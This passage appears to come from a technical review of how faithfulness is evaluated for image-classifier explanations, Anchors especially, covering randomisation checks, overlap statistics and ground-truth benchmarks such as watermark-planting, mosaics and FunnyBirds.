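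The same design would improve an overlap test. In a photograph with one object, a rule may cover the object because the classifier relied on it or only because there was nothing else to name. If there were two equally prominent objects, a method that made no use of the classifier would choose the wrong one about half the time.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. First, random noise gets an almost perfect score, because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other. Second, a partly randomised network keeps some of its behaviour, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. In a ResNet-34, signals can bypass a randomised layer through skip connections, and the class scores before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated. Strong signals from lower layers also tend to stay influential.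 By their theorem, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more after randomisation is at most about 3%.

Binder and colleagues recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect, not as a way to rank methods. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but clearly better when they tested the heatmaps by blurring the highest-scoring parts of the image.

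Newer versions have not settled the matter. One, which *REPEAT* (2024) describes, compares the complexity of heatmaps from trained and random networks, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered heatmap. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the score as the relative increase in complexity,

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network})-\xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})},$$

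where $\xi$ is the complexity of the heatmap. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Grad-CAM's scores on three versions of the randomisation test were zero or very small for every network. The study concluded that these tests were unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

### Random weights and anchors

No published study seems to have applied the randomisation test to image anchors. An anchor depends on the classifier more than Guided Backpropagation seems to, because the search calculates precision from the classifier's labels. If a random network gave every altered copy the same label, the empty rule would pass with a precision of 1, and there would be no region to compare with an annotation. If the labels varied, the rule would describe which superpixels affected them. A bright dog on a dull lawn might affect the labels most, so the rule could overlap with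 the dog and be faithful to a network that had learned nothing about dogs.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports the closest result, using a method that also treats the network as a black box and hides parts of the picture. Shuffling the weights of the first layer gave a rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps of 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the procedure. Shuffling only the fourth layer gave a correlation of 0.92. This high correlation could mean that the method missed a real change, or that the change in this layer barely affected the output.

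Any test of anchors should therefore also record how much the labels change. It should keep the superpixels fixed, since the segmentation doesn't depend on the classifier and can produce overlap with the annotation by itself if the segments follow the object.

### How much a high overlap should change one's mind

An invented calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose that a classifier uses the labelled object in 70% of images. A faithful rule has high overlap with the object's outline in 80% of those images and in 10% of the others. An unfaithful explainer, which tends to name whatever is in the middle, has high overlap in 60% of all images. Then

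$$P(\text{high overlap}\mid\text{faithful})=0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59,$$

$$P(\text{high overlap}\mid\text{unfaithful})=0.60.$$

By Bayes' rule, a high overlap multiplies the odds that the explainer is faithful by 0.59/0.60, which would lower a 50% probability to 49.6%. A low overlap would raise it to 50.6%, so neither result is informative.

Using more images would hardly help. Distinguishing a rate of 59% from one of 60% takes about 19,000 images, given a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator would also have to know both rates to within a fraction of a percentage point, which is unrealistic.

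The table changes the assumptions. The last column again starts from 50%.

| Assumption that changes | High overlap if faithful | High overlap if unfaithful | Probability of faithfulness after a high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.60 | 50% |
| The unfaithful explainer overlaps in only 20% of images | 0.59 | 0.20 | 75% |
| The classifier uses the object in every image | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
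| The classifier never uses the object | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Faithful rules are short and overlap in only 40% of images where the classifier uses the object | 0.31 | 0.60 | 34% |

The best way to make overlap stronger evidence of faithfulness is to make accidental overlap rare. If an unfaithful explainer usually overlaps the object, being certain that the classifier uses the object adds only seven percentage points to the probability that the explanation is faithful. If the classifier never uses the object, high overlap is strong evidence against the explanation. High overlap can also count against an explanation when evaluators measure it by IoU, because short rules may fall below the pass mark even when they are correct.

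The choice of dataset alone can reverse the conclusion. The centre of the image fell on the object in 69.6% of cases on PASCAL VOC and 27.8% on COCO. If these figures replace the 60% for the unfaithful explainer and everything else stays the same, a high overlap lowers the probability of faithfulness to 46% on PASCAL VOC and raises it to 68% on COCO.

Overlap is much more informative, even under the original assumptions, if the evaluator can sort images by whether the classifier uses the object. With one image of each kind, a faithful explainer has high overlap where the classifier uses the object and low overlap where it doesn't with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An unfaithful explainer produces the same result with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Observing this result therefore triples the odds that the explainer is faithful, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Five pairs with this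 result would raise it above 99% if the pairs are independent.

Averaging over all images hides this difference, because the faithful explainer's low scores on images where the classifier ignores the object offset its high scores on the others. The evaluator has to sort the images by whether the classifier uses the object, but relying on the explanations to do this would assume that the explanations are faithful. Instead, the evaluator can change the images and observe how the classifier responds, or build a classifier whose evidence is already known.

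## Tests where the correct explanation is known in advance

An evaluator can control what a classifier relies on by writing the classifier, by planting the only useful feature in its training data, or by combining photographs so that only some of them should support the label. In each case the correct explanation is known in advance, so nobody has to mark the evidence by hand. The approaches differ in how sure the evaluator can be that the classifier works as intended.

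### Classifiers written by hand

A hand-written classifier follows a known rule, so explanations of its decisions can be checked against that rule. Guidotti, one of the researchers behind ABELE, published seneca-img, a generator of such classifiers, in 2021. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) describe it in their review of tests with built-in ground truth, *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*. Each image has a black background divided into a grid of cells, and half of the images contain a certain pattern. The classifier checks only whether the pattern is present, so the pattern is the correct explanation.

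The grid cells can serve as superpixels for scoring a rule. Suppose the pattern fills three cells and the classifier returns "present" only if all three are intact. If the recipe keeps each cell outside the rule half the time, a rule naming two of the three has a precision of 1/2, and only a rule that includes all three reaches 1. Anchors should therefore return exactly those three cells, with a pixel precision and pixel recall of 1. A rule that names all three and one black cell has a pixel precision of 3/4. It is fair to expect high recall here because the classifier's output depends on every cell of the pattern.

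seneca-img covers only one pattern at a time. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) allow several in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*. Their pictures contain circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each shape. A formula multiplies the number of shapes of each kind by a weight, and these weights are the ground truth. They used the formula itself as a classifier and then trained a network to imitate it.

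Weights can be the wrong ground truth for a rule. In the version for classification, the label is 1 if, for example, the number of circles minus half the number of squares is at least zero. The label is then 0 only when the picture contains squares and no circles. In a picture with two circles and two squares, one circle is therefore enough for the label 1, and a correct anchor names either circle. Scoring this anchor against the weights, which are equal for both circles, would make it seem to have missed one. The evaluator therefore has to work out which rules are correct, even when the classifier is fully transparent.

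### Planting the only useful feature

Testing with a trained network is more realistic, but the network may learn from something other than the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares pairs of networks trained on images of an object, such as a dog, pasted into a scene, such as a bedroom. One network learns to name the object and the other learns to name the scene, so the dog should matter more to the first. This design predicts which network relies more on the dog, but not how much either network relies on it.

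Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that when the object and the background both predict the label, a network can use either. They checked this on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on it was highly accurate given only the animal and given only the background, so the assumption that a correct explanation had to name only the background was wrong.

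Their solution is to make the original content of the photographs useless. For two bird species, they keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. A classifier that looks only at the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

Next, they alter the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph in one class. With $r=0.5$, the birds carry no information about the label, so a network that does much better than 50% accuracy must be using the watermark. On 200 test photographs, a network that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy by luck.

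Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way on pairs of similar species. Each network's photographs had one of five alterations: blur, noise, a watermark, or a change in brightness or hue. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. A heatmap for one of these networks should put nearly all of its score inside the altered region, but none of the five explanation methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random heatmap would have put 40% there. The five methods included LIME but not Anchors.

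For explanations that select features without ranking them, Zhou and colleagues define two scores that amount to pixel precision and pixel recall, with the altered region as the marked region. Precision is the safer score for a rule, because recall can penalise a faithful one. A network with near-perfect accuracy must use something inside the altered region, but it might recognise a watermark from one letter, so a faithful rule needn't cover the rest. As with small lesions, a superpixel much larger than the watermark also limits the best possible score.

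When a photograph has no watermark, a network can use the absence of a mark as evidence, so Zhou and colleagues count every place where a mark could have appeared as part of the correct region. An anchor may be unable to include those places. If the perturbation method paints hidden superpixels grey, no altered copy gains a watermark, so the label never changes and Anchors returns the empty rule.

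The result changes if the fill comes from other photographs, half of which have a watermark. The fill replaces the relevant superpixel in half of the copies and adds a watermark in half of those, so the label changes in a quarter of all copies. The empty rule then has a precision of 3/4 and fails, while a rule that includes that superpixel has a precision of 1. An evaluator should therefore either score only the watermarked photographs or use a fill that can add a watermark.

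### Mosaics of ordinary photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, neither plant a feature nor hide anything. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, in random positions. Each photograph keeps the size the network saw in training, so only the borders between photographs look unusual. An explanation of the target class should lie on the two photographs of that class. If $R(a)$ is the sum of a heatmap's positive scores in area $a$, the Focus score of a mosaic $m$ is

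$$F(m)=\frac{R(\text{first target photograph})+R(\text{second target photograph})}{R(m)}.$$

A heatmap unrelated to the classifier has an average Focus score of 0.5. For a rule, Focus is the pixel precision when the two target photographs are the marked region. Pixel recall would make no sense, because nobody expects a classifier to need every pixel of both photographs.

One mosaic is weak evidence about a short rule, because a random pair from 40 equal superpixels falls entirely on the target photographs 24% of the time. For two-superpixel rules, an average of 60% of superpixels on the target photographs over 100 mosaics would be almost three standard errors above chance.

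Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six heatmap methods on several convolutional networks and datasets. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network, were consistently reliable. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced explanations that hardly depended on the class.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extended the test to include the negative scores that some methods give to parts that count against a class. These scores should lie on the other two photographs. Counting both positive and negative scores gives the usual measures of a classifier's errors, such as sensitivity and specificity. Rules have no negative scores, so the extension adds nothing for them. Under the paper's formulas, any rule that touched a target photograph would have a sensitivity of 1, and any rule that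 touched one of the others would have a specificity of 0.

Their check of the Focus score itself is more useful. They tested whether the explanation methods rank in the same order on different mosaics, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The ImageNet test used 10,000 mosaics, ten for each class.

| Photographs in the mosaics | Agreement, ResNet50 | Agreement, VGG11 |
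|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The rankings were fairly stable for ResNet50, except when the two classes looked alike, but they changed with the network. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best average Focus score of eight methods for ResNet50 but the fifth best for VGG11. LIME's explanations in this experiment were sets of superpixels without individual scores, so its results are the closest to what a rule would get.

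Mosaics would pose a further difficulty for anchors, because an anchor explains the label the classifier gave, while a heatmap method can explain any class the evaluator chooses. ResNet50 ranked the target class first on only 63% of the ImageNet mosaics, and VGG11 on 35%. The evaluator would have to discard the other mosaics or redefine the label, for example as "the target class is among the top five", which was true of 87% of the mosaics for ResNet50 and 59% for VGG11.

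The test also assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by grass, and a mosaic contains two photographs of cows and one of a dog on a lawn. A faithful rule might include the dog's lawn, which would lower its score. Arias-Duart and colleagues accept that this makes Focus scores too low, and they use such cases to look for biases in the network. Scores can also be too high, which is harder to notice. If only the cow photographs contain grass, a rule based on the grass and a rule based on the cow both get perfect scores. Fresz and colleagues add that an explanation consisting of a single pixel in the right photograph would also get a perfect score, so a rule's Focus score should always be reported with its rule precision.

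### The blame problem

When an explanation of a trained network gets a low score, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may not use the evidence the evaluator expected. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem and argues that it affects tests with synthetic data as much as tests that remove features. In one example, a dataset contains four clusters of points, and its ground truth treats the horizontal feature as irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary depends on that feature. An explanation that correctly identifies the network's use of the feature would therefore count as wrong under the dataset's ground truth.

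The same thing can happen with images. Suppose every picture of one class has a bright mark in each of cells 1 to 4 of a 16-cell grid, and pictures of the other class have no marks. An evaluator takes the four cells as the correct explanation. But a network can classify every picture perfectly by checking only cells 1 and 2, because the other two marks add no information. If it assigns pictures to the marked class only when both of those marks are visible, the rule {1, 2} has a rule precision of 1 and describes the network exactly. Its pixel recall is 1/2, because it covers two of the four marked cells.

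Another network might return the label when any two of the four marks are present. The table shows how four rules score against the planted cells, and then against what each network needs. The last two columns give each rule's highest IoU with any of the minimal sufficient sets, which are the smallest groups of cells that keep the label by themselves.

| Rule | Pixel precision, planted cells | Pixel recall, planted cells | Best IoU if the network needs cells 1 and 2 | Best IoU if the network needs any two marks |
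|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| {3, 4} | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 5} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Scoring explanations against the planted cells favours {1, 2, 3, 4}, although the first network ignores cells 3 and 4. It also gives {1, 2} and {3, 4} the same score. An explainer could get a perfect score by naming every bright cell, without ever querying the network.

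Zhou and colleagues' random labels solve part of this problem, because they prevent an accurate network from relying on anything outside the planted region. They don't determine which part of that region the network uses, and the four-cell example would have the same result with random labels.

### Three replies to the blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the ground truth from models simple enough to interpret directly, such as logistic regression. If an explanation disagrees with such a model, the explanation is wrong. seneca-img has the same advantage. But Akhavan Rahnama concedes that a method may explain simple models well and still fail on the complex ones it was designed for, and that each type of model needs its own definition of the correct explanation.

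A second reply is to keep the trained network and test which cells it relies on. Covering cells 3 and 4 doesn't change the first network's label, but covering either cell 1 or cell 2 does, so the evaluator can use {1, 2} as the correct explanation instead of all four planted cells. For the network that needs any two marks, covering one or two cells never changes the label, so the evaluator has to try every combination, but four marks have only 16.

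The third reply is to score a rule against every minimal sufficient set, as in the last column of the table, where six pairs are equally correct. A test that accepted only {1, 2} would mark down five equally good anchors. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart write in their review that only one correct explanation exists for a particular case, which is too strict for rules.

Anchors may also return a rule that isn't quite sufficient by itself, because its precision threshold is below 1. Suppose six cells have marks and any two are enough. The rule {1} then fails only when all five other marks are hidden, so its precision is 31/32, or about 0.97. This passes a threshold of 0.95, and Anchors would select {1} over any pair because its coverage is higher. But the IoU of {1} with each minimal sufficient pair that contains cell 1 is only 1/2.

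A fairer test would score the search against the rules that meet Anchors' own criteria under the same recipe. With 16 cells and a single fill, there are 65,536 possible copies, so a computer can label them all and calculate the exact precision of every rule. This tests whether the search finds a correct anchor, but not whether that anchor is a good explanation, which depends on how much a reader minds the one copy in 32 where it fails.

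### Removing parts of synthetic birds

A recent test that relies on interventions comes from Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), who describe it in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds by Hesse and others. Each bird consists of a beak, an eye, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and each class has its own combination of parts. The training images include birds with parts missing, so that a bird without wings is not a strange input for the network. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for bird $x$ and $x\setminus S_j$ is the same bird without part $j$, the true importance of the part is

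$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

The formula addresses the blame problem because it measures what the network does, so the ground truth doesn't depend on the network having learned the intended combination of parts.

For the image test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They dropped three of the 50 classes because some birds differed only in colour. They then trained the last layers of a ResNet50 and compared the results of six explanation methods with the true importance of the parts. In the table, similarity measures how much the estimated and true distributions of importance overlap, with 1 for a perfect match. AUC measures how well a method separates important pixels from random ones, with 0.5 for chance. Divergence measures how badly the explanation fits the true distribution.

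| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

No method came close to the ground truth on similarity, and LIME ranked last on that measure but first on the other two. The differences in similarity mean little, because the top three methods' scores varied from bird to bird with a standard deviation of about 0.43. LIME and KernelSHAP have a high AUC at least partly because Quickshift separates the silhouette from the background before either method queries the network. A rule made of the same segments would also have this advantage, whichever part of the bird it included.

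The framework includes one rule-based method, LORE, but only in a separate test on tabular data. LORE fits a decision tree to altered copies of a record and takes its rule from the tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted its output to a score for each feature, so they didn't test the rule itself. LORE came second of six methods, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.98 for the plain gradient and 0.56 for LIME. The gradient's near-perfect score is unsurprising because the test defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient.

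That result illustrates a general difficulty with ground truth that comes from an intervention, which is correct only for the property the intervention tests. Removing one part at a time tests which parts are necessary. If either the beak or the wings alone would be enough for the label, the formula can give both an importance of zero, and the anchor {beak} gets no credit even though it is correct. Training on incomplete birds probably makes such redundancy more common, because the network learns to recognise a bird from whatever parts remain.

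FunnyBirds would nevertheless suit a test of anchors well. The network's training data includes incomplete birds, and if the six parts serve as superpixels, each bird has only 64 versions. An evaluator could run the network on all 64, find every minimal sufficient set of parts and check whether Anchors returns one of them. This would take about 30,000 calls to the network for the 470 silhouettes that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept for validation.

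### The cost in realism

Images whose correct explanation is known in advance tend to be less like ordinary photographs. In seneca-img the background is black, so a hidden cell looks like any other empty cell, and the test avoids the problem of choosing a fill. Using grid cells or bird parts also avoids segments that cut across the evidence. A good score on such a test therefore shows mainly that the search works.

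A bad score is more informative than a good one, because if Anchors can't find a three-cell pattern on a black background, it is unlikely to do better on a more complicated image.

Zhou and colleagues use real photographs, so the problems of fill and segmentation remain, but their networks learn an easy artefact instead of the difference between two birds. This is a good model of a network that relies on a printed code on an X-ray, but not of one that combines many weak clues. Mosaics come closest to normal use, since they work with existing networks and any labelled photographs, but they only show whether a rule picked the right photograph. According to Fresz and colleagues, Rao, Böhle and Schiele made the mosaic's ground truth more certain by giving the network a separate output for each photograph, so that no information could pass between photographs. This guarantees which photograph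 an output depends on, but it requires changing the network.

### The 2026 review of image tests

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart identified 16 proposals for testing image explanations against built-in ground truth in a review published in February. Thirteen measure how well an explanation lines up with a known region, so a rule could be scored by pixel precision or a similar measure. Only five, all of which combine images into a grid, can be applied to a user's own photographs.

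The 16 studies tested 32 explanation methods in total and did not agree on which was best. The review concludes that results depend heavily on the network and the dataset, and that these tests have reproduced the disagreement they were meant to settle. Some of the studies' differing results may not be contradictory, because the studies used different networks, measures and selections of methods, and some never identified a best method. But the ranking from any one study is weak evidence of how the same methods would perform on other networks or datasets.

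The 32 methods do not include Anchors or any other method that returns rules. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients appear most often, in 11 studies each, and LIME appears in eight. The review sorts the methods' outputs into scores for features, examples and concepts, with no category for rules. According to Akhavan Rahnama, Guidotti's 2021 study did include ground truth for rule-based explanations, but the generator for it was separate from the one for images.
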